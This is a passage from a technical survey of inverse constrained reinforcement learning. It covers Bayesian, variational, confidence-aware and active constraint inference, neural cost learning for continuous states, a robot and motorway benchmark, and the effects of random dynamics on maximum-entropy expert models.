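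*Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar) brought this approach to ICRL. Its method can learn from fragments of trajectories, or even unconnected state-action pairs, and tolerates suboptimal demonstrators. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) later added a hierarchical version, which saves computation by inferring constraints in parts of the environment and then combining the results. The main weakness of these methods is scale. Baert and colleagues note in their 2023 preprint that the methods define constraints as a set of discrete states, which rules out continuous states.

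Another source of evidence is how people rank demonstrations. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024), a person ranks groups of demonstrations, and the method infers constraints of varying severity from the ranking. It doesn't have to compute a new policy at every iteration, which reduces computation. A ranking can also include behaviour that breaks the constraints to different degrees, giving direct evidence of danger that flawless demonstrations lack. This requires a person to do the ranking and a source of worse trajectories.

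For continuous states, Liu and colleagues proposed variational ICRL in their benchmark paper. It gives each state-action pair a feasibility φ(s, a) between 0 and 1, where 1 means fully permitted, and defines the cost as 1 − φ. Instead of predicting φ itself, a neural network f predicts a Beta distribution over its possible values:

φ(s, a) ~ Beta(α₁, α₂), where [α₁, α₂] = log(1 + exp f(s, a))

The second formula just keeps both parameters positive. The Beta distribution has a density at x proportional to x^(α₁−1) (1 − x)^(α₂−1) and a mean of α₁ / (α₁ + α₂). Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10) both have a mean of 0.9, but their standard deviations are about 0.09 and 0.03. The network can therefore represent different degrees of certainty with the same mean.

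The exact posterior is too hard to compute, so training looks for the closest approximation q by maximising

E_q[log p(D | φ)] − KL(q(φ | D) ‖ p(φ))

The first term rewards distributions that make the demonstrations D likely. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that penalises departures from the prior p(φ). Earlier methods penalised only the size of the cost. Liu and colleagues point out that this divergence also regularises the cost's variance.

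Learning a distribution over costs may not help much against overfitting. Baert and colleagues used costs learned with the simulated ant to train a simple point robot and an ant with two disabled legs. The variational cost did far worse than their own, while the cost from the single-estimate method that Malik, Anwar and colleagues introduced in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* came close to theirs. Many things can make such a transfer fail, but modeling a distribution over costs clearly did not prevent it. One likely reason is that variational ICRL returns the mean constraint, which discards most of the uncertainty it models.

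### Choosing a level of confidence

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the mean with a quantile. It interprets the feasibility φ(τ) of a trajectory as the fraction of people who would judge it safe, and again puts a Beta distribution over this unknown fraction. The user chooses a confidence level C, and the method uses the 1 − C quantile of the distribution. For 90% confidence, this is the 10% quantile, the value that the true fraction has a 90% probability of reaching or exceeding.

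The quantities α₁ − 1 and α₂ − 1 act as counts of evidence for and against a trajectory. With n pieces of evidence for it and none against, the distribution is Beta(n + 1, 1), whose 1 − C quantile is (1 − C)^(1/(n+1)).

| Favourable evidence n | Mean | Value used at 50% confidence | At 70% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
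| 49 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

At 90% confidence, a trajectory without evidence gets a feasibility of 0.10 and so a cost of 0.90. With more evidence, the differences between the columns almost vanish. The method therefore assigns high costs to unfamiliar behaviour at first and lowers them as demonstrations accumulate. This is a deliberate form of overfitting, but the user decides how much to accept.

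In the actual method, a neural network compares each new trajectory with every expert trajectory and produces fractional counts for both sides. Training adjusts the network so that the chosen quantile makes the demonstrations likely. The counts are therefore learned similarities rather than independent observations, so the stated confidence is only as good as the network's calibration. Subramanian and colleagues tested calibration on 500 simulated trajectories, half of them feasible. Their method was better calibrated than variational ICRL on four simulated robots and about the same on a fifth.

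The main experiments used the same five robots, with random noise in their movements, and two highway tasks. At 70% confidence, fewer than 30% of trajectories broke a constraint on every robot task except a biased pendulum, where all the methods did poorly. The paper presents this as agreement with the confidence level, but confidence is supposed to be the probability that the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one, not the share of trajectories without violations. A constraint that is too loose might cause anything from hardly any violations to one on every run, depending on how wrong it is.

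On a simulated walking robot with 150 demonstrations, Subramanian and colleagues raised the confidence level from 30% to 50%, 70% and 90%. Each increase reduced violations but also lowered the reward. They found that 70–80% worked best for their tasks.

The same relationship provides a test for whether to collect more demonstrations:

1. Choose a confidence level and the reward the policy should reach.
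2. Learn the constraint at that confidence and train a policy under it.
3. If the reward is too low, collect more demonstrations and repeat. Otherwise stop.

With the confidence fixed at 80%, the walking robot got a higher reward as the number of demonstrations rose from 100 to 200 and 300, while violations ended below 20% each time. Raising the target reward from 1,000 to 2,000 required more demonstrations. However, a low reward can be a misleading sign that more demonstrations are needed, because the true constraint may make the target unattainable or the training algorithm may fail to find a good policy. In either case, someone could keep collecting demonstrations without ever reaching the target.

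Comparing every new trajectory with every demonstration is also slow. The robot experiments took an average of 80 hours on a machine with two Nvidia A100 processors, and the highway experiments took 95. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the method scales poorly to very large demonstration sets and cannot guarantee that the final policy will satisfy the true constraints.

### Filling the gaps

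One way to get data where a learner is uncertain is to generate it artificially. Xu and Liu's uncertainty-aware ICRL (2024) adds generated trajectories to a limited set of demonstrations. A survey by Liu and colleagues lists it as a generative-model approach for demonstrations that cover only part of an environment. Generated trajectories can make a neural network less sensitive to chance patterns in a small data set. But if the generator was trained on the same recordings, its trajectories provide no independent evidence about whether an unvisited street is safe.

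The other option is to ask the expert. Papadimitriou and colleagues suggested using their posterior to do this, and *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) develops a version for robots with continuous states. This version represents the unknown constraint by a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives an estimate and a variance at every point. The variance is small near the data and grows further away.

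The data consist of places where a demonstrated path touches an obstacle. If a path is locally optimal, no small change can shorten it without breaking a constraint. A bend that the known constraints do not explain must therefore be a point of contact with an unknown one, much as a taut string bends only where it presses against something. This is far better evidence of danger than an expert's absence, since it locates the obstacle's edge. Each round then works as follows:

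1. Fit the Gaussian process to the contact points and the direction of the edge at each one.
2. Draw several plausible obstacle shapes from it.
3. On the edge of each shape, find the point with the largest variance.
4. Choose a start and a goal for which the shortest safe path is likely to touch the edge near that point.
5. Request those demonstrations and add them to the data.

Qiu and colleagues compared this active method with choosing start and goal points at random. For a simulated quadcopter, the active method correctly classified 99.19% of 27,000 points as safe or unsafe, against 94.23% for random choice, so it made about a seventh as many errors. On three obstacle shapes for a simpler vehicle, its accuracy was between 99.56% and 100%, against 94.92% to 99.12% for random choice. Most of the improvement came near the obstacles' edges. Qiu and colleagues also saw fewer errors on a real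 robot arm with seven joints, but gave no accuracy figures because the seven-dimensional space was hard to sample.

Someone has to be available to provide the demonstrations, and some requests may be unsafe. In the experiments, most start and goal points needed an estimated safety probability of at least 55%, but the threshold for some was only 30%. The method also assumes known, deterministic dynamics and demonstrators who take locally shortest paths. If a person stays half a metre away from a table while walking around it, they violate the shortest-path assumption, and the method may overestimate the table's width by half a metre.

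## How can cost learning scale to continuous states?

Scobee and Sastry's greedy method chooses constraints from a list of candidates, but nobody can list the states of a continuous space. An engineer could cut each state variable into ten intervals and treat every combination as a cell. Twenty variables would then give 10²⁰ cells, and a computer checking a billion of them per second would need about 3,200 years for one pass. The simulated ant in the experiments below has 113 state variables, so even two intervals per variable would give about 10³⁴ cells.

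The greedy method also has to sweep over all the states repeatedly for every constraint it adds. These sweeps use a table of transition probabilities, which nobody can produce for a walking robot.

Demonstrations would cover almost none of such a grid. Anwar and colleagues used ten recordings of 1,000 steps each from the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot with 18 state variables. Those recordings can reach at most 10,000 of the grid's 10¹⁸ cells. A learner that treated every cell separately would have no evidence about the rest, so learners need a way to apply evidence from one state to similar states.

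### A network instead of a list

Cost learning can scale to continuous states by using a neural network that takes a state and an action as input and outputs a feasibility φ(s, a), the estimated probability that the action is allowed. Similar inputs usually produce similar outputs, so a demonstration also raises the feasibility of nearby states. This generalization can fail at a sharp boundary, where a safe state and a dangerous one are almost identical.

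A trajectory's feasibility φ(τ) is the product of the feasibilities of its steps. If a step has feasibility φ, its cost can be either 1 − φ or −log φ. The two are nearly equal when φ is close to 1, but as φ approaches 0, 1 − φ approaches 1 while −log φ grows without limit. At φ = 0.01, for example, they are 0.99 and 4.6. The logarithm also turns the product into a sum, so the −log φ costs of the steps add up to −log φ(τ).

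To train the network, we replace the yes-or-no constraint in the maximum entropy model with φ. The probability of a trajectory becomes exp(r(τ)) φ(τ) / Z, where Z is now an integral over all trajectories. With θ for the network's weights, the average log-likelihood of N demonstrations is

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ [r(τᵢ) + log φ(τᵢ)] − log Z

Nobody can compute Z for a robot, but training only needs the gradient of L:

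1. The reward does not depend on θ, so the first term contributes (1/N) Σᵢ ∇log φ(τᵢ).
2. The gradient of log Z is (1/Z) ∫ exp(r(τ)) ∇φ(τ) dτ.
3. Since ∇φ = φ ∇log φ, this equals ∫ [exp(r(τ)) φ(τ) / Z] ∇log φ(τ) dτ. The bracket is the model's own probability of τ, so the integral is an average over the nominal policy π.

The result is an expert average minus a nominal-policy average:

∇L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇log φ(τᵢ) − E[∇log φ(τ)], with τ drawn from π

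The learner can estimate the second term by running the nominal policy in a simulator.

On a small grid, this reduces to the comparison of visits from the first section. Suppose each cell has its own parameter u, which the sigmoid function turns into a feasibility φ between 0 and 1. The gradient for u is then (1 − φ) × (expert visits − policy visits). If the policy enters a cell once per run and the expert never does, the cell's feasibility falls. In a network, all states share the same weights, so an update for one state also affects similar states.

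### Training the policy from samples

The nominal policy also has to come from samples, since planning over all the states is impossible. A policy gradient method runs the current policy, records what happens, and makes the actions that turned out better than usual more likely. With ψ for the policy's parameters, the gradient is

∇J(ψ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) Aₜ]

The advantage Aₜ is the expected return after action aₜ minus the policy's average return from the same state. The return here is the sum of r − λc, so once λ is large enough, the update makes an action with high reward but high safety cost, such as tailgating, less likely.

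The formula contains no transition probabilities. A trajectory's probability is a product of policy terms and transition terms, and only the policy terms depend on ψ. Taking the gradient of the logarithm removes the transition terms, so the simulator only has to produce next states.

A gradient estimated from one policy's trajectories is reliable only for similar policies. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which researchers at OpenAI published in 2017, reuses each batch for several updates but removes the incentive for large changes. Let ρ be the new probability of a recorded action divided by its old probability. PPO maximises the average of

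min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A]

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two limits. With ε = 0.2 and an old probability of 10%, a good action earns no further credit once its probability passes 12%, and a bad one earns none for falling below 8%.

### The first neural method

Anwar and colleagues combined these pieces in a paper for the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their method repeats four steps:

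1. Train the policy with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier under the current cost, 1 − φ.
2. Sample trajectories from it.
3. Update φ up to ten times by comparing those trajectories with the expert's.
4. Stop the updates early if φ has changed too much, then return to the first step.

The classifiers are small, with one hidden layer of 20 units for the half-cheetah and two hidden layers of 40 units each for the ant. The derivation assumes a maximum entropy policy, but the listed weight of the entropy bonus is zero in every experiment, so the trained policy only approximates the assumed one.

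Because the likelihood favours forbidding too much, Anwar and colleagues subtract a sparsity penalty, δ(1 − φ(τ)), for every expert and sampled trajectory, with δ set to 0.5 or 0.6. If we average this penalty over the sampled trajectories, it multiplies the downward push on each by 1 − δφ(τ). Setting δ to 0.5 halves the push for a trajectory that the network still rates as fully feasible, and barely changes it for one that it already rates as forbidden. The penalty slows the spread of constraints but cannot reverse it. It also applies only to trajectories that the expert or the policy produces, so elsewhere the cost depends on how the network extrapolates.

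Retraining the policy after every update of φ would take too long, so Anwar and colleagues reuse old trajectories with importance weights. Each step's weight is its new feasibility divided by its old one. If an update lowers an action's feasibility from 0.8 to 0.4, each recorded instance counts half as much. An exact correction would multiply the ratios along the whole trajectory, but these products can vary enormously. A ratio of 0.99 on each of 1,000 steps gives a weight of 0.00004. Using each step's ratio alone avoids this but requires assuming that Z hardly changes and that the steps are independent.

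These approximations get worse as φ changes, so the method limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies in both directions. It stops updating φ when an estimated bound exceeds 10 in the forward direction or 2.5 in the reverse direction. The forward bound, twice the logarithm of the average trajectory weight, is not valid in general. If an update only lowers feasibilities, the average weight is below 1 and the bound is negative, but a divergence can't be negative. The reverse bound is valid, so the method still has a working limit.

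The experiments used three tasks. In a small grid world, an agent should drive round a track collecting rewards, but it can earn more by stepping back and forth on one rewarding tile. The half-cheetah and the ant earn reward for distance covered and can move backwards more easily, so Anwar and colleagues forbade positions below x = −3. The learner received one demonstration for the grid, ten for the half-cheetah and 45 for the ant.

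The method reached expert-level reward and violations on all three tasks. A plain classifier trained to separate expert from policy data did much worse, but an adversarial baseline that adds log φ to the reward did as well as the method. Only a later test on different robots showed that both baselines had forbidden too much. In further tests on the half-cheetah, removing either the importance weights or the early stopping hurt performance.

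### When expert and learner visit the same states

The likelihood gradient raises φ where the expert goes and lowers it where the policy goes, but they often visit the same states. Suppose the expert spends two steps on a stretch of road and the current policy spends five. The difference in visits is 2 − 5 = −3, so φ falls there even though the demonstrations show that the stretch is safe.

Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, argue that these conflicting updates slow training and can mark demonstrated states as infeasible. They saw such errors when they ran Anwar and colleagues' method on a simulated robot arm. Their remedy treats demonstrated states as positive examples and the policy's states as unlabeled, because even a trajectory that breaks a rule is safe for much of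 its length. Each round then works as follows:

1. Keep only the policy's trajectories that earn at least as much as the demonstration from the same start, with an allowance for imperfect experts.
2. Measure how far each state on them is from the nearest demonstrated states, and mark those beyond a threshold as reliably infeasible.
3. On each trajectory, also mark the state closest to those already marked, since the true boundary may lie nearer to the demonstrations.
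4. Train a classifier to separate the demonstrated states from the marked ones, including those marked in earlier rounds.

Most states near the demonstrations never receive an "infeasible" label, which removes much of the conflict. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) describes an earlier variant that trains a classifier to separate demonstrations from all the policy's data, then moves its decision threshold. Peng and Billard prefer to use distances because many other positive-unlabeled methods assume that the expert's and the policy's data are distributed similarly over the safe region.

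In one test, the learner had to infer a robot arm's hidden speed limits from 30 demonstrations. Peng and Billard measured the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions as their intersection divided by their union. Peng and Billard's method scored 0.87 and broke the limits on 3.5% of steps, while Anwar and colleagues' method scored 0.77 and broke them on 28%. On the half-cheetah, Peng and Billard's method had the highest overlap but the second-lowest violation rate.

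A test with tall cylinders as obstacles shows that a low violation rate can hide overfitting. The arm broke the true constraint on only 0.5% of steps, but only 48% of what the method marked as infeasible was actually infeasible. The amount of overfitting depends largely on the distance threshold. With a threshold of zero, the method marks nearly everything the experts did not visit as infeasible, which is the trivial solution again. For the half-cheetah, Peng and Billard chose the threshold by assuming that about 80% of the states visited by an unconstrained policy were infeasible. Someone who did not know the constraint would have to guess that figure.

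### Five robots and a German motorway

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark to compare methods on the same tasks, using a driving simulator and five simulated robots with hidden position limits. The driving simulator uses HighD, a set of recordings from German motorways. They divided these recordings into 3,041 scenarios of under 1,000 steps each. The learner controls one car and observes 76 features, such as its speed and the distances to nearby cars. The other cars follow their recorded paths, so they presumably cannot react to the learner's car.

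The table gives the share of test runs in which each learned policy broke the hidden constraint.

| Task | Hidden constraint | Anwar and colleagues | Plain classifier | Adversarial | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | x ≥ −3 | 40% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Ant | x ≥ −3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | x ≥ −0.015 | 73% | 58% | 100% | 39% |
| Walker | x ≥ −3 | 19% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
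| Swimmer | x ≤ 0.5 | 88% | 84% | 42% | 59% |
| Motorway speed | at most 40 m/s | 31% | 33% | 14% | 24% |
| Motorway gap | at least 20 m | 41% | 33% | 19% | 31% |

No method was best on every task. Liu and colleagues' variational method had fewer violations than Anwar and colleagues' method on every task except the ant, and it earned the most reward before any violation on the half-cheetah, ant and pendulum. Anwar and colleagues' method had a 40% violation rate on the half-cheetah, which is very different from the expert-level result in their own paper. This may be partly because the benchmark counts a run as a failure after a single step past the limit, while Anwar and colleagues averaged violations over time steps. Training runs also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points.

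The adversarial method had the fewest violations on the motorway, but it often drove off the road. Its average rewards were −19 and −17, while the other methods averaged between −1 and 5. The others' standard deviations were 10 to 12, too large to rank them by reward. All the methods struggled to prevent collisions, especially under the gap constraint. When Liu and colleagues imposed both motorway constraints at once, rewards fell considerably but violation rates hardly changed.

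They also tested imperfect experts by adding random actions until 20%, 50% or 80% of the half-cheetah demonstrations contained a violation. Learned policies broke the constraint more often as that share rose. Anwar and colleagues' method was the most robust, perhaps because it weighs visits against each other, so one bad visit is not decisive, but it too deteriorated sharply at 80%.

The benchmark has several weaknesses. Liu and colleagues adjusted the limits until they affected behaviour but still allowed an agent that knew them to do the task. Agents trained to keep a two-second gap, or 60 metres at typical motorway speed, kept leaving the road to maintain it. A speed limit of 35 m/s failed because many cars in the recordings were already exceeding it at the start.

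The robot constraints are also very simple, as each depends on a single coordinate, so success on them does not show that a method can find a complicated boundary. Zhang and colleagues later assumed the form x ≥ θ and estimated θ from one expert trajectory. They got −2.98 for the half-cheetah, close to the true −3, but −2.05 for the ant. A neural network is much harder to justify if someone already knows the form of the constraint.

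Liu and colleagues also tested the methods on 7×7 grids, where they could compare learned and true constraints directly. Most methods matched the expert's behaviour but marked too many cells as forbidden. The sparsity penalty and the variational method's prior had little effect on this error.

### The price of the nested loop

All these methods train a policy inside the loop that trains the cost. Liu and colleagues estimate that the computation is proportional to KL(M + N)/B, where K is the number of rounds, L is the maximum number of steps in a trajectory, M is the number of simulated episodes per round, N is the number of trajectories used to update the cost, and B is the batch size. One run took two to four hours on a robot and 10 to 12 hours on the motorway. Testing four methods on five robots with five random seeds requires 100 runs, or 200 to 400 hours.

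Many implementations save time by giving the policy only a fixed number of updates in each round, as Peng and Billard do. The nominal average in the gradient then comes from a policy that may not have adapted to the latest cost. The policy may keep visiting a forbidden area because it has not yet learned to leave, so the cost there continues to rise. The learner also estimates both gradients from samples, which adds random error. Halving the typical sampling error takes four times as many trajectories.

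The neural methods also lose the greedy method's 63% coverage guarantee, because the proof of that guarantee requires a finite list and exact probabilities. Neural network training can stop at a poor local optimum, and an imperfect policy can distort the evidence. In 2024, Yue and colleagues pointed out that the sampling efficiency of existing ICRL methods was unknown. They proposed two exploration strategies with proven bounds on the number of samples needed. One strategy reduces a bound on the cost error, and the other restricts the exploring policy.

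Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, obtain guarantees for continuous states and actions by giving up neural networks. They infer the expert's whole objective, written as a cost to minimise, rather than a separate safety cost. They assume that states and actions lie in a bounded region and that the cost and dynamics change smoothly and at a limited rate.

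One method expresses the assumption that the expert is optimal as linear conditions, one for every state and action. It writes the unknown functions as weighted sums of fixed features, checks the conditions at randomly chosen points, and solves a single convex optimisation problem. It therefore never has to retrain a policy, but it needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state.

A standard result for this kind of random sampling gives a sufficient number of samples that does not depend on the dimension of the state. With n unknown weights, (2/ε)(n + ln(1/β)) samples are enough to ensure, with probability 1 − β, that the solution violates at most a fraction ε of the conditions. For 50 weights, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, that is about 11,400 samples.

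But a small fraction of broken conditions could still include a serious error in one small region of the space. Ruling that out using smoothness alone requires samples near every point. At one sample per tenth of each variable's range, 20 variables again require about 10²⁰ samples. A guarantee that covers every state therefore has the same problem as listing cells, unless we know more about the structure of the cost.

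### Shortening the inner loop

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) still uses the nested loop, training a policy under each new constraint as Kim and colleagues do. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps both loops but shortens them by updating the policy after each new expert sample instead of waiting for complete trajectories. This also saves memory.

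Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, remove the loop altogether for reward learning. In the maximum entropy model with a uniform reference policy, an expert's action probabilities satisfy

log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / ε + constant

Q is the value of taking action a and then continuing optimally, V is the value of the state, and ε sets how random the expert's policy π is. V does not depend on the action, so the gradient of log π with respect to the action equals the gradient of Q divided by ε. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into expert-like actions, estimates this gradient from the demonstrations alone.

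The method fits Q to those gradients and computes V from Q. The gradients do not determine an offset b(s), which raises or lowers the value of every action in a state equally. A second stage therefore chooses the offset that keeps the implied rewards small and gives terminal states a value of zero. The third stage calculates the reward as Q(s, a) − γV(s′).

On six tasks, training took 0.43 to 1.87 hours, 41–69% less than the fastest competing method on each task. An alternative that learned from fixed data but kept the loop took 2.1 to 6.8 hours, so most of the time saved probably comes from removing the loop. But the method outputs a reward, so anyone who wants a policy still has to train one afterwards.

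The same idea is not straightforward to apply to safety costs, because the demonstrations do not determine the offset b(s). With a known reward, one could subtract the recovered reward from it and treat the difference as a penalty, but a wrong offset would give some safe states high penalties and some dangerous states low ones.

Zhang and colleagues instead learn the safety cost without running RL during cost learning, and train a policy only once, after the cost is finished. They fit a dynamics model to the expert's transitions, add noise to short sequences of the expert's actions, and run the original and noisy versions through the model. If the noisy version earns more reward, including the estimated value of its final state, the expert passed up a positive reward advantage, so a cost network learns to give that version a high cost. On the demonstrations, the network learns to predict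 no violations and to satisfy approximate optimality conditions.

On the ant with its hidden position limit, the resulting policy broke the constraint on about 15 of 1,000 steps, compared with 82 for an earlier method that also avoids new exploration. On a one-legged hopper, the figures were 18 and 111. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their method with the nested-loop methods in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, so these results do not show whether it is as accurate.

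Removing the loop also makes the result depend on the dynamics model, which is least reliable away from the demonstrations. The noisy stretches must leave the demonstrated path to reveal a danger. If the model wrongly predicts a higher reward there, the network learns to penalise safe behaviour.

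## What goes wrong when the dynamics are random?

Scobee and Sastry's model of expert behaviour assumes that every action has a fixed outcome, so it cannot distinguish what the expert chose from what happened by chance. For example, a driver who chooses to brake at the right moment on an icy road may stop in time or slide into the junction by chance.

Random outcomes cause two problems. First, the learner's model of the expert can be wrong, in which case the learner may invent a constraint to explain outcomes that were due to chance. Second, even under a correct model, a careful expert will sometimes end up in a forbidden state through bad luck, so a learner that expects flawless demonstrations may discard a real constraint.

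### Two sources of randomness

The maximum entropy principle selects the most random behaviour that fits the demonstrations. Under random dynamics, part of that randomness comes from the environment. The probability of a trajectory is

P(τ) = p(s₀) Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, and averaging over trajectories turns each term into an entropy:

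H(τ) = H(s₀) + Σₜ H(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) + Σₜ H(aₜ | sₜ)

The policy does not affect the first term. The middle sum is the entropy of the environment, and the last sum is the causal entropy, the randomness of the actions given the states reached. An agent cannot change the dynamics, but it can raise the middle sum by choosing actions with unpredictable results. Baert and colleagues therefore warn that maximising the whole trajectory entropy favours actions with uncertain and possibly hazardous outcomes.

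Suppose action A has one outcome, action B has four equally likely ones, and all the rewards are equal. If the agent chooses B with probability q, the trajectory entropy is

−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) + q ln 4

The derivative of the trajectory entropy is ln((1 − q)/q) + ln 4, which is zero at q = 0.8, where each of the five possible trajectories has a probability of 0.2. The causal entropy leaves out the term q ln 4, so its maximum is at q = 0.5.

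An expert with no preference might well choose each action half the time. A learner using trajectory entropy predicts B 80% of the time and treats the shortfall as evidence of a constraint. A cost c on B multiplies the odds of B by exp(−c), so the learner needs a cost of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 to lower the odds from 4:1 to 1:1. More demonstrations don't correct this false cost, because they only confirm the even split.

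This cost depends on how much detail the state contains. If B leads onto a busy road and the state also records which of 25 equally likely cars is passing, B has 100 outcomes and the invented cost rises to ln 100 ≈ 4.6, even though B is no more dangerous.

### Treating luck as a choice

Another way to extend the model is to multiply the exponential of the reward by the probability of the outcomes:

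P(τ) ∝ exp(r(τ)) Πₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

This removes the preference for actions with many outcomes, because four outcomes, each with probability 1/4, together count as much as one certain outcome. But the model now gives too much weight to unlikely high rewards. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 2, while action B gives 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The total weight of B is 0.1e¹⁰ + 0.9e⁰ ≈ 2,204, against e² ≈ 7.4 for A, so the model predicts that the expert will choose B with probability 0.997.

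This is the same as scoring each action by log E[exp(r)]. The causal model instead scores each action by its expected reward, E[r], which is 2 for A and 1 for B, so it gives B a probability of e¹/(e¹ + e²) ≈ 0.27.

The optimism arises because the exponential gives good outcomes extra weight, as if the agent could choose them. Among trajectories that begin with B, the optimistic model gives the win a probability of 99.96%, although the true probability is 10%. To match an expert who gambles 27% of the time, a learner using this model would have to assign a cost of about 6.7 to a harmless gamble.

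The two faults are different, as the predictions for both examples show:

| Score given to an action | Chance of B, four equal outcomes | Chance of B, gamble |
|---|---|---|
| E[r] + entropy of the outcome (trajectory entropy) | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| log E[exp(r)] | 0.50 | 0.997 |
| E[r] (causal entropy) | 0.50 | 0.27 |

Random dynamics may harm Anwar and colleagues' method less than its derivation suggests. They state their trajectory model for deterministic dynamics, but they train the nominal policy with PPO, which averages rewards over the outcomes that occur in the simulator. This training therefore has no built-in bias toward policies that rely on lucky outcomes.

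### The soft Bellman equations

The causal model has a convenient recursive form. With V(s) for the value of a state and Q(s, a) for the value of an action in it, the equations for a task of fixed length without discounting are

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The sum runs over the allowed actions, and a forbidden action has probability zero. A program starts from the values of the final states and works backwards one step at a time. In the first equation, the program takes a plain average over next states, because the agent must act before it knows which one will occur. The exponentials appear only in the second and third equations, which describe the agent's choice of actions.

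The ordinary Bellman equation sets V to the largest Q, and the "soft" version replaces this maximum with the logarithm of the sum of e^Q over the actions. In the gamble, Q is 2 for A and 1 for B, so V is ln(e² + e¹) ≈ 2.31. This equals the policy's expected reward, 1.73, plus the entropy of its choice, 0.58.

Baert and colleagues use a version with a discount factor. It subtracts a learned cost from the reward and divides Q and V in the exponent by an entropy weight β. A smaller β describes a more precise expert. At β = 0.5, for example, the probability of the gamble falls from 27% to 12%.

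### Forbidding an action because of its risk

These equations correct the model of the expert, but a careful expert can still enter a forbidden cell by chance. On a grid where a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and otherwise in one of seven other directions, a step past a forbidden cell has a 1.4% chance of ending in it. If 100 careful experts each take one such step, the chance that at least one of them enters the cell is 76%. If one does, Scobee and Sastry's method removes the cell from its list of candidates.

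McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, solve this by judging the action instead of its result. An action is allowed only if its chance of leading to a bad state x is no higher than a threshold ψ(x):

p(x | s, a) ≤ ψ(x)

At ψ(x) = 0, no action that could lead to x is allowed. At ψ(x) = 1 there is no constraint. The method adds constraints one at a time, like the earlier greedy method:

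1. Compute the soft values under the constraints found so far.
2. For each candidate state, set ψ to the highest risk of entering it that any demonstrated action carried. Raise ψ further if some neighbouring state would otherwise have no allowed action left.
3. Compute the ratio F = exp(V_new − V_old) at the start state, where V_new includes the candidate constraint.
4. Add the candidate with the smallest F, since adding a constraint multiplies the likelihood of a demonstration by 1/F.

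F replaces the shrinking partition function. If we forbid B in the gamble, V falls from 2.31 to 2 and F is 0.73, the probability that the expert would have chosen A without the ban. McPherson and colleagues compute F for all candidates in the same backward pass as the values, so the computation scales with problem size as it does in the deterministic method.

An expert who slips into the forbidden cell no longer erases the constraint, because the step carried a risk of only 1.4%. But if an expert takes a 40% risk just once, the threshold rises to at least 0.4 for everyone, even if the step ends safely.

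McPherson and colleagues tested the method on a grid with the slipping rule above, using 100 simulated demonstrations. The first three constraints it added raised the likelihood sharply, and the gains fell off after the fourth. According to the paper's text, the method had recovered the true constraints by the fifth addition. According to the figure caption, however, the sixth addition was a mistake at the edge of the demonstrated area, and the method missed the true constraints beyond it. Even with random dynamics, demonstrations contain little evidence about places far from the expert's route.

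The test also gives little evidence about whether the method can learn an expert's tolerance for risk. McPherson and colleagues fixed the threshold at 0.25 for every state. Away from the edges of the grid, a move enters any given neighbouring cell with a probability of either 90% or 1.4%, so any threshold between the two would have forbidden the same moves.

Thresholds of this kind apply to one step and one state at a time. With ψ = 0.25, an action with a 20% chance of entering each of three bad cells is allowed, even though it enters a bad cell 60% of the time. Ten consecutive steps with a 20% risk each are also allowed, even though they lead to at least one bad outcome in 89% of runs. The method also needs the transition probabilities and a finite list of states. Baert and colleagues object that having to enumerate the constraints rules out continuous problems and large discrete ones. McPherson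 and colleagues themselves question whether people weigh probabilities as the model assumes, and suggest replacing the plain average with a measure of risk closer to human judgement.

*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) also uses maximum causal entropy, but it learns penalties instead of bans. A penalty of 2 makes an action about 7.4 times less likely without ruling it out, so the demonstrations can include an occasional violation without contradicting the model. However, a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty.

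### Constraints that hold on average

A budget for the whole run avoids some of the problems with single-step thresholds. In *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) learn soft constraints, such as using at most 3 units of energy per run on average. They argue that hard constraints are inadequate under random dynamics because a policy can rarely reduce the probability of a violation to zero.

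Their method keeps every policy it has trained and alternates between two steps. The first finds the policy with the highest reward whose expected cost is within the budget d, and adds it to the collection Π. The second finds a new cost:

maximise over c the smallest J_c(π) among the policies in Π, subject to J_c(π_E) ≤ d

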